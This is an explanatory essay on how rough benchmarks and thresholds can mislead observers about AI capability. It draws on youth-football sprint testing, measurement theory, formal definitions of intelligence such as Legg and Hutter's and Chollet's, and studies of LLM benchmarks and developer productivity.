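# Can a rough benchmark of intelligence mislead observers about how capable an AI system has become?

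## How can a measure of intelligence mislead?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Examples include school exams, intelligence tests, and the problem sets researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most people use a benchmark score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want to know. They usually compare it with a threshold, a value they take as the sign of some level of capability. Capability here means what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not a test has shown it.

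People judge AI progress by several kinds of threshold. Some wait for a system to beat the average human on an exam. Others track the length of task it can finish (its "time horizon") or its place on a composite scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Still others argue over whether it qualifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. These thresholds are all rough, because nobody has worked out exactly how they relate to the abilities they are meant to indicate. A system can therefore pass a threshold without having the ability, or gain the ability while the threshold still looks far off.

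Football offers a clearer example of how a measure can mislead. Sports scientists have given sprint tests to thousands of young players and can compare the results with the players' later careers.

### From ability to score

A football club that wants good players might time every applicant over 20 metres. The ability it cares about is playing football well, the quantity it measures is straight-line speed, and the score is the stopwatch time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the lack of a good scale for AI progress, describes two steps in getting from the score back to the ability. The first goes from the score to the quantity and the second from the quantity to the ability, and either can go wrong.

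Errors in hand timing can be larger than the differences in speed a club would want to detect. *Analysis of the Validity and Reliability of the Photo Finish® Smartphone App* (Marco-Contreras, Bataller-Cervero and colleagues, 2024) cites differences of up to 0.19 seconds between people timing the same distance by hand. In *Comparison of hand and electronic timing during 20 and 30 m sprints* (Bogataj and Ignjatovic, 2019), 40 schoolchildren were timed both ways, and the hand times over 20 metres were 0.21 seconds faster on average. *Validity and reliability of speed tests used in soccer* (Altmann, Ringhof and colleagues, 2019) includes a Norwegian data set in which national-team players were 1.4% faster over 20 metres than second-division players, a difference of roughly 0.04 seconds on a run of about three seconds.

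If one coach times everybody with the same constant error, the ranking is still correct, but the error can change who meets a cut-off. A club that times by hand but copies its cut-off from a rival with electronic gates will accept players who are too slow by about the size of the error.

The hop from speed to football is longer. Höner, Leyhr and Kelava (2017), in *The influence of speed abilities and technical skills in early adolescence*, followed 14,178 boys from the German talent programme, of whom 89 became professionals. The future professionals had indeed sprinted faster at age eleven, on average. But in the authors' statistical model a typical step up in technical skill multiplied a boy's odds of turning professional by 2.59, and the same step up in speed multiplied them by only 1.15. (Fast boys also tend to be skilful, which leaves speed less to explain by itself.)

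A sprint also doesn't measure how well a player reads the game. Agility tests try to, by making the player react to a light or to another person's movement. Altmann and colleagues searched for studies checking whether such tests separate better adult footballers from weaker ones, or match what players do in games, and found none. In Australian football and rugby league, agility tests did separate levels of play when pre-planned running drills did not, and researchers mostly credit the better players' anticipation and decisions. Straight sprints are much easier to set up, so there are far more data on them.

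### False alarms and missed crossings

Setting a threshold on the score makes two errors possible. A false alarm occurs when the score passes the threshold but the system lacks the capability. In a missed crossing, the system has the capability, but its score has not passed the threshold or nobody has checked.

Hohmann and Siener (2021), in *Talent Identification in Youth Soccer*, supply real numbers for both. They studied 502 boys who had taken fitness tests at about age eight and went on to play football. Five of the tests went into a single score, with the 20-metre sprint counting most. By the under-17 age group, 41 of the boys had reached the highest league in the study. With the line at the 84th percentile, the score picked out 24.4% of those 41 and turned away 86.3% of the rest. In whole boys, that works out at roughly this:

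| | Reached the top league | Did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above the line** | 10 (correct) | 63 (false alarms) |
| **Score below the line** | 31 (missed crossings) | 398 (correct) |

The score carries some information, since about 14% of the boys above the line reached the top league, compared with 7% of those below. But it is a poor guide to any one boy's prospects. Most who passed never reached the top league, and three quarters of the boys a club would have wanted scored below the line. Some of these errors arise because no test at age eight can capture a boy's growth and coaching over the next eight years. A test of present ability would probably do better.

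Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower cut-off caught 51.2% of the future top players but turned away only 78.3% of the others, which means about 11 fewer misses but 37 more false alarms. *Evolution of soccer talent identification criteria*, a review of research since 1976, reports the same trade-off in a study of 22,843 German under-12s. To reduce both errors at once, a club needs a better proxy. The table also has no row for a gifted child who was ill on the day of testing, which is the "nobody has looked" kind of missed crossing.

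### What the numbers can carry

The claims a score can support also depend on its scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets them out. An ordinal scale gives only order, as with class ranks, where the pupil in first place may be one mark ahead of the second or forty. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 60 metres is twice as long as 30 metres.

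A pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly has 50% more correct answers than one who answers four, but Lewis points out that it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at maths. Counting correct answers gives a ratio scale of answers, but equal gaps in score may not reflect equal gaps in ability. Stevens himself classed raw scores as ordinal, along with street numbers and the hardness of minerals, in the table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces. Sprint times have the same problem as a measure of footballing ability. If one player runs 10% faster than another, nobody knows how much better at football that makes them.

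A rough measure can still be reliable for ranking. As long as speed and footballing ability tend to go together, the faster of two otherwise similar players is probably the better one. A ranking isn't enough to tell whether someone has reached a threshold, because somebody also has to know which score counts as "good enough". The fastest boy in a weak school may be far below it. Judging how far away a threshold is also requires each point on the scale to represent the same amount of progress. A pupil who has climbed from 20 marks to 50 on the way to 80 is halfway there in marks, but might have nearly all of the hard learning still to come.

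Some philosophers think the usual division between ordinal and interval scales is too blunt. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* makes this case and notes that researchers in psychology, economics and medicine routinely average ordinal scores, which the textbook rule forbids. The criticism seems fair, since exam marks probably do carry some information about how far apart students are. A more basic dispute is whether traits such as intelligence are quantities at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Joel Michell argues that test-makers have assumed they are without seriously checking, while Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that their statistical models test the assumption indirectly.

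Even a good test stops showing differences in ability near the ends of its scale. If a good twelve-year-old and a mathematics professor take an arithmetic test meant for ten-year-olds, both will get full marks, which is called a ceiling effect. If the ten-year-olds take a university exam, they will all score zero, and they may all score zero again after two more years of steady learning. This is a floor effect. Anyone watching only the university exam would report two years of no progress, and would have little warning before the children scored their first marks.

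### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how far a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) held that the question of construct validity arises whenever no outside measure or agreed body of content fully defines the quality of interest. Electronic timing gates provide an outside measure of sprint speed, but intelligence has no equivalent. It is a "construct", an attribute that people postulate and expect to show up in test performance.

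Their worked example shows how to check what a test measures. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with career aims or social class, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. This conclusion rests on several correlations together, and a new result could reopen the question.

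Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this thinking to machine-learning benchmarks, which they treat as measuring instruments much like intelligence tests. They adopt the view that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the test alone. They borrow the image of a bridge whose spans lead from the tested tasks to similar ones, from those to the ability in general, and from the ability to a decision. If one span is weak, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold. A player's 20-metre time may be good evidence that he is faster than another player but very bad evidence that the club should sign him.

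A rough proxy can become more precise. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first had only touch to tell hot from cold, and they came to trust mercury somewhat because its readings roughly agreed with touch. Mercury then proved more regular than touch (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time), and eventually a theory of heat explained why. People now trust the thermometer over touch. Early intelligence tests partly followed the same path. People first trusted them because their results agreed with teachers' judgements, and later trusted the tests over the teachers. But the tests still lack a theory that would fix the size of a unit of intelligence as physics fixed the degree.

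### Two tests, one line

Suppose a club wants to know whether its under-20 squad is "as quick as the professionals", with the professionals' average as the threshold. It could reasonably test over 10 metres or 20, and the answer can depend on which it chooses. Altmann and colleagues list a study of 45 Brazilian players in which the under-20s were ahead of the professionals by 0.14 standard deviations over 10 metres but behind by 0.38 over 20 metres (a standard deviation is the usual spread among players).

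Combining the two tests doesn't settle whether the under-20s are quick, because the result depends on how the tests are weighted. With equal weights, the squad scores (0.14 − 0.38) / 2 = −0.12, just below the line. But short sprints are more common than long ones in a match, so a coach could defend giving the 10-metre test more weight. Once its share goes above about 73%, the same players are over the line. Timing them can't show which weighting is right, because "quick" doesn't specify how much starting fast should count relative to running fast.

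The 10-metre gap is tiny, and with 45 players it could well be due to chance. Cases where the choice of test matters are often this close, since a group far above the line would pass either test.

### Who pays for the error

The two errors are rarely equally bad. Hohmann and Siener could treat them as equal because local football clubs have room for every promising eight-year-old, but a training centre with a handful of places would have to weigh them differently.

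A misleading AI benchmark can harm different people in different ways. A forecaster who uses a benchmark threshold to date some change in the world will be years off if the ability arrives well before or well after the score. Companies may tie safeguards to a test result. If the test then misses a dangerous system, that system goes on the market without them, and a false alarm holds back a harmless one. Regulators have a further difficulty because a threshold written into law is slow to change after the test behind it has stopped working. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that benchmark results already inform policy. Members of the public mostly hear that a system has passed or failed some test, and use that to decide whether to trust it with a medical question or ignore it altogether. A laboratory deciding when to lock down a risky model has good reason to set a low threshold and accept false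 alarms, while a hospital deciding when to let a system work unsupervised should set a high one.

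## Would a formal definition of intelligence remove the problem?

A physical theory fixed the size of a degree on the thermometer. Some computer scientists have hoped to do the same for intelligence by defining it mathematically. A score computed from an exact definition would measure intelligence itself rather than a stand-in for it, so it couldn't mislead observers about the ability the way a sprint time can mislead them about footballing talent.

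The best-known attempt at a formal definition is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

### Universal intelligence

In their scheme, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, and it returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess with fair coins is always one head, but a clever player will notice if the coins are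 biased and change the guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes μ (its "Kolmogorov complexity"). The formula weights each environment by 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The score is the sum of the weighted rewards.

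E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same rule. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

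The formula gives sensible scores in some easy cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns reward in only one environment, which has little weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the top score.

No computer can run AIXI, and no program can work out K in general, so nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Hutter accept that a practical test could only sample the environments. They compare this to testing for randomness, where a sequence can pass every test anyone has tried and still contain a hidden pattern. So any practical test could again produce false alarms.

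### The choice of reference machine

"The shortest program" is undefined until someone picks a programming language. Theorists do this by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there is no standard one. Legg and Veness (2011) use two real languages in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* to show how the choice affects the weights. A machine resembling Lisp gives environments built around lists short programs and therefore large weights, while one resembling Prolog favours environments built from logical rules.

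Suppose there are only two environments, a list game and a rule game. On the Lisp-like machine the list game has a 1-bit program and the rule game a 3-bit program, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On the Prolog-like machine the weights are the other way round. (Real programs would be far longer.) Agent A is good at lists, and agent B is better at rules:

| | Reward in list game | Reward in rule game | Score, Lisp-like machine | Score, Prolog-like machine |
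|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.425 | 0.8/8 + 0.2/2 = 0.200 |
| **Agent B** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4/2 + 0.8/8 = 0.300 | 0.4/8 + 0.8/2 = 0.450 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B on the second, though neither has changed. With the threshold for "intelligent" set at 0.4, each agent would pass on one machine and fail on the other.

The choice of machine changes K by at most a constant, which is the usual defence. Any reference machine can simulate any other if it first loads an interpreter, so the two machines' program lengths never differ by more than the length of that interpreter. But K is in the exponent of each weight, so a difference of two bits changes a weight fourfold, which was enough to reverse the ranking above. With an interpreter of 100 bits, about as much data as a dozen typed characters, a weight can change by a factor of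 around 10^30. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine.

### How far the scores can move

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter work out the harm the constant can do. They first explain why it is harmless in a related problem. A program that predicts the next digit of a computable sequence, using the same kind of weights, makes a limited number of mistakes, and a different machine adds only a limited number more. An agent can't always recover from its mistakes, because one early action may permanently cut off its later options.

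Their simplest construction uses such an action. It adds an environment with two doors, where the left leads to full reward forever and the right to none. This environment gets 99.9% of the weight, and the remaining 0.1% is shared among all the environments in their old proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is as legitimate as the old one. But any agent that goes left now scores above 0.999 and any agent that goes right scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. The person choosing the weights can look up which door AIXI would take and make that the bad one, so the supposedly perfect agent can score as close to zero as they like.

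The constant does not prevent this. Cutting the ordinary environments to a thousandth of their weight is equivalent to making each of their programs about ten bits longer. In the other direction, the old machine needs only a short description of the two doors. The two machines are therefore close by the usual standard, but AIXI's scores on them are nearly as far apart as possible.

Leike and Hutter also prove the converse, that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward forever after the agent first departs from it. With the right weights, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. If only a fixed number of steps count, some weighting gives all agents the same score.

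Leike and Hutter, who call the measure "entirely subjective", show that no agent does as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If one did, it would rank higher under any choice of weights. But for every agent, one can construct environments that reward exactly its choices and punish all others, so any ranking of two agents can be reversed by putting enough weight on an environment that suits the lower-ranked agent.

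### Natural machines

These machines are obviously rigged, and the natural reply is to forbid them. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that one could limit the complexity of the reference machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural". Markus Müller proposed giving each machine more weight the more easily the others could imitate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to require that the reference machine have a short interpreter on some trusted machine, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine.

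Legg and Veness tested the reply using random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as environments. They ran most of their learning programs on 10,000 samples each. On the longest runs, of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. An agent acting at random scored zero and came last, several standard learning methods came next, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. Small changes to the machine, such as allowing more symbols on its tape, left the results much the same.

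This is decent evidence that a machine chosen without trying to favour any agent can give sensible results. But Legg and Veness tried only one machine with minor variations, on agents that mostly differed a lot in sophistication. MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, also ranked lower on shorter runs, so the ranking depended on the time allowed. Rankings would probably be less stable among agents closer in ability, as they were among the footballers over 10 and 20 metres.

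Legg and Veness also argue that a very powerful agent will score well on any machine if it can practise on sample environments first. This deals with the two doors, since an agent that had gone through the wrong door in practice would avoid it in the test. It helps less with the limited agents that people can build, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of machine remains important for these.

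A simple machine is not neutral either, because it favours small abstract puzzles, which have short programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Even environments under that limit can be hard to understand. Legg and Veness found many 30-symbol programs incomprehensible, and 30 symbols in their version of BF come to roughly 100 bits. Still, an AI system that improved only at long, complicated work would barely move on such a scale, and anyone watching the score would miss how capable it had become. Legg and Veness consider a machine modelled on the real world, which would give likely problems more weight, but it would be far harder to build, and somebody would have to decide what goes into the model.

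### A test for any kind of mind

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had been deriving tests from the same mathematics since the 1990s. His C-test consists of letter puzzles with a calculated complexity. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has complexity 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has complexity 12. Each puzzle has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of machine matters less. Legg and Hutter report that the test gives sensible results with people, but they object that it is passive because the test taker never has to explore or act.

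Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, then proposed a test that could be given to any biological or artificial system, present or future, and stopped at any time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe several differences from Legg and Hutter's measure. The designers select environments that separate good agents from bad ones. The test starts easy and adjusts its complexity and speed to the agent's performance. The result is the level of complexity and speed the agent reaches, rather than an average over all environments.

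When researchers gave a prototype test to people and to simple learning programs, the people did not clearly score higher. Legg and Veness suspect that the test's environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than humans. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list other possible causes (the prototype did not adapt, its patterns were too simple, and it had no social element) and conclude that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

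The researchers were surely right, but they relied on a prior belief that people are more intelligent than a basic learning program. When the test result contradicted that belief, they distrusted the test, although nobody had found an error in the mathematics. Psychologists first checked intelligence tests in the same way, by comparing the results with teachers' judgements. Even though this test started from a formal theory, it still needed construct validity.

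A test also needs an interface that the subject can use. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention a woman with locked-in syndrome whom others thought was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. The two researchers therefore define more universal tests that take the best result over many possible interfaces and speeds. No examiner can try them all, so a low score never quite rules out the ability.

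### Efficiency instead of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet says he thinks the search for one absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person is good at many sports but would not survive on Venus, and human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are nearly optimal at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest one. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated range of tasks.

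He also objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. His definition is about how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Slightly simplified, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

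T is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of that course. The three quantities in the fraction are shares of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share already in the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing when the starting system is combined with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

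Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both need experience of 0.3. On Chollet's measure, a system that starts with priors of 0.1 scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, while one that starts with priors of 0.5 scores 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. Both would get the same result on a test of skill, but the first is twice as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

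Someone must decide which tasks are in scope, how much each is worth, and what level of skill is sufficient. A test built on the definition also has to assume what its subjects already know. Chollet proposes assuming the knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry, and the ARC-AGI puzzles follow this plan. The formula also needs a fixed reference machine, since it too uses shortest programs. The choice of machine probably matters less here, because the lengths are not in an exponent. But if the list game and the rule game are the whole scope, exchanging their values can reverse the ranking of two learners, as changing the weights did before.

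Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective", the same words Leike and Hutter used as a criticism, and he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. Readers can at least see his choices, whereas they could easily mistake the choice of reference machine for a technicality.

The same system can also rate high on one definition and low on the other. An example is a gigantic table that lists a good action for every situation. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent works inside, so by their definition the table is highly intelligent if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. On Chollet's measure it scores close to zero, because it contained the answers from the start and had nothing left to learn. Legg and Hutter's definition is better for someone worried about what a system could do tomorrow, while someone who wants to know whether it will cope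 with a job nobody has prepared it for needs Chollet's.

Researchers continue to propose new definitions of intelligence and dispute existing ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues that neither Legg and Hutter nor Chollet specify what kind of internal organisation makes success intelligent. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a measure that needs no goals, and answers the objection that it merely redefines the word by noting that there is no agreed definition to depart from. That is a fair defence, but without an agreed definition, a high score on the measure can't settle whether a system has the ability that someone else was asking about.

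Legg and Hutter now use their measure loosely. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that they do not use the score literally. They acknowledge that the tasks could be restricted to those of human interest, and that the choice of machine may have practical consequences. They set no numerical threshold for human-level AI on the scale. The 2007 paper could not have supplied one, since Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. Genewein and colleagues instead define human level by comparison with the median person across most cognitive tasks.

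## Does a high score show that the ability is there?

Nobody can compute a formal measure of intelligence for a real AI system, so people use practical benchmarks instead. Most of these now test large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can answer questions, write code and use software tools. When a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, people usually conclude that it can reason mathematically. That conclusion depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Reviewers have found weaknesses in almost every benchmark they examined.

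### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189. An LLM then screened out plainly irrelevant papers, leaving 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445.

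For each paper, a reviewer recorded which ability the designers wanted to measure, what tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed from the results. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short questions, and a model gets a mark if its answer exactly matches the official one. These were some of the weaknesses:

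| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 21.8% |
| A contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| No complete real-world tasks | over 90% |
| Only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Questions chosen only because they were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Questions reused from exams or earlier benchmarks | 38.2% |
| A special answer format required | 21.1% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
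| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |

Some of these weaknesses make models look better than they are. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for LLMs. Old exam questions may also be in the model's training data, so it may have memorized the answers.

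Other weaknesses make models look less capable than they are. A model that solves a problem can lose the mark for giving its answer in the wrong format. It can also lose the mark if the scoring program accepts only an exact match, as was the case for at least some questions in 81.3% of the benchmarks.

The lack of statistics matters most when people compare models with similar scores. If a model would get 70% right in the long run, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. It could easily score 65 or 75 by luck, so a five-point lead over another model may not reflect any difference in ability.

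The reviewers judged only what designers wrote in their papers, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has published evidence for it. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most recent papers are from 2024, so the review omits many newer benchmarks that companies now quote.

### Separating ability from score

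Kearns (2025), a co-author of the review, has tried to deal with faulty benchmarks statistically in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Most abilities have many benchmarks. One may have wrong answers in its key and another may have leaked into the training data, but a method that combines them all should give a better estimate than any single score.

Researchers already had two such methods. The first comes from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a hidden ability that affects all the scores. They treat whatever that ability doesn't explain in each score as measurement error. The method works less well for LLMs because they differ enormously in size (the number of adjustable values inside them). Large models do better at nearly everything, so the "ability" the method calculates mostly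 reflects size.

The second method, from computer science, builds on the finding that the performance of LLMs rises predictably with size. It condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict its scores on other tasks. But it doesn't allow for measurement error, so if a benchmark has a quirk that favours certain models, the quirk becomes part of their estimated ability.

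Kearns combines the two in the structured capabilities model. An LLM's size helps determine its abilities, and those abilities determine its scores, apart from some error on each test. If one of two LLMs of the same size does better on several logic tasks, the method estimates that it has more logical ability, since size can't explain the difference. If it does better on only one of those tasks, the method attributes more of the difference to error.

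Kearns applied all three methods to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores. The new method fitted the scores better than the psychologists' method did, on measures that penalise needless complexity. Unlike that method, it did not produce one dominant factor that merely tracked model size. It also predicted scores on kinds of tasks not used to fit it better than the computer scientists' method did.

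This is an improvement, but combining tests only cancels errors that differ from test to test. If a hundred football clubs time their players by hand, the average of their times will still be too fast, because they all share the same error. Over 90% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review contained no complete real-world task, and no statistical method can recover an ability that none of the tests requires. Kearns's predictions were of other benchmark scores, so their success doesn't show that the estimated abilities carry over to work.

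Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that before writing any test, researchers should say how they expect an ability such as reasoning to relate to narrower tasks and to other abilities such as working memory. A high score would then be good evidence of reasoning only if the model's other scores fitted the expected pattern. Cronbach and Meehl similarly checked a test of anxiety against friends' ratings of tenseness.

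### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can have an ability and still use it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

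The questions come in families of four close variants of one original question. The designers kept an original only if it was easy to explain, it needed no expert knowledge and a wrong answer would make a model look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

On a single try, the five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a family of variants only if the model succeeded consistently across the variants and repeated runs. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

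Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. The five best models solved every family at least once when given several tries, so they had the capability but lacked consistency. A score of 97% is good evidence that a model can count mugs, but a poor reason to let it count them repeatedly without anyone checking its answers.

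Images caused 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped far less with images than with text, so the models were probably misreading the images in the first place.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because its designers looked for questions that a model had already answered wrong. This also complicates comparisons over time. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress on the exam over six months. Some improvement was likely anyway, since models will usually do better the next time on a question that one model got wrong through bad luck. People make careless mistakes too, so 85.8% should be compared with how consistently a person would answer, which is probably below 100%.

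### Developers with and without AI

Programming is a good field for comparing benchmark scores with real work, because models score well on coding benchmarks and programmers use them heavily. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

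The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial is strong evidence about those developers using the tools of early 2025, but weaker evidence about anyone else. Sixteen people is a small group, the range of plausible effects ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown, and somebody who has worked on a project for years has less to gain from help than a newcomer. The trial also measured whether AI helped an expert, not whether it could have done the task alone. The most general lesson may be that users' impressions are a poor proxy as well, since the developers still believed AI had sped them up after they had done the work.

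METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It estimated that developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR did not trust these figures and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the study or did not take part. As a result, the study was most likely to miss the tasks where AI helped most.

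### Code that passes its tests

A coding benchmark usually grades a solution by running automatic tests on it. The maintainers of a software project, who decide what goes into it, also want code that others can read and change later. METR checked how far the two standards differ by giving 18 real tasks to an early-2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. None of the passing solutions was ready to use, and METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix each one. Common faults included missing tests and poor documentation.

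A larger METR study in 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject code written by people. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. The models would probably have had more changes accepted if they could have done the same.

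The software tests missed faults mainly because they checked only whether the code worked, rather than because a computer did the grading. A computer can apply demanding standards if somebody writes them down. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a benchmark of tasks that junior bankers do, such as building a financial model in Excel. Bankers wrote an average of 150 criteria for each task, and an AI system checked the work against them. The AI system agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

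### Whole pieces of work

The bankers' tasks took a person five hours on average and sometimes as long as 21. Nine models tried them, and the best, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half the criteria. The bankers' verdict depended heavily on what they were judging the work for:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Ready to send to a client | 0% of outputs |
| Usable after light edits | 13% of outputs |
| Completely unusable | 27% of outputs |
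| Worth building on | 69% of bankers |

A journalist could truthfully report, based on the same spreadsheets and slides, either that AI can't do a junior banker's work or that most bankers would find it useful.

Other tests of whole projects have given similarly low results. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety gave AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as game development, product design and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%.

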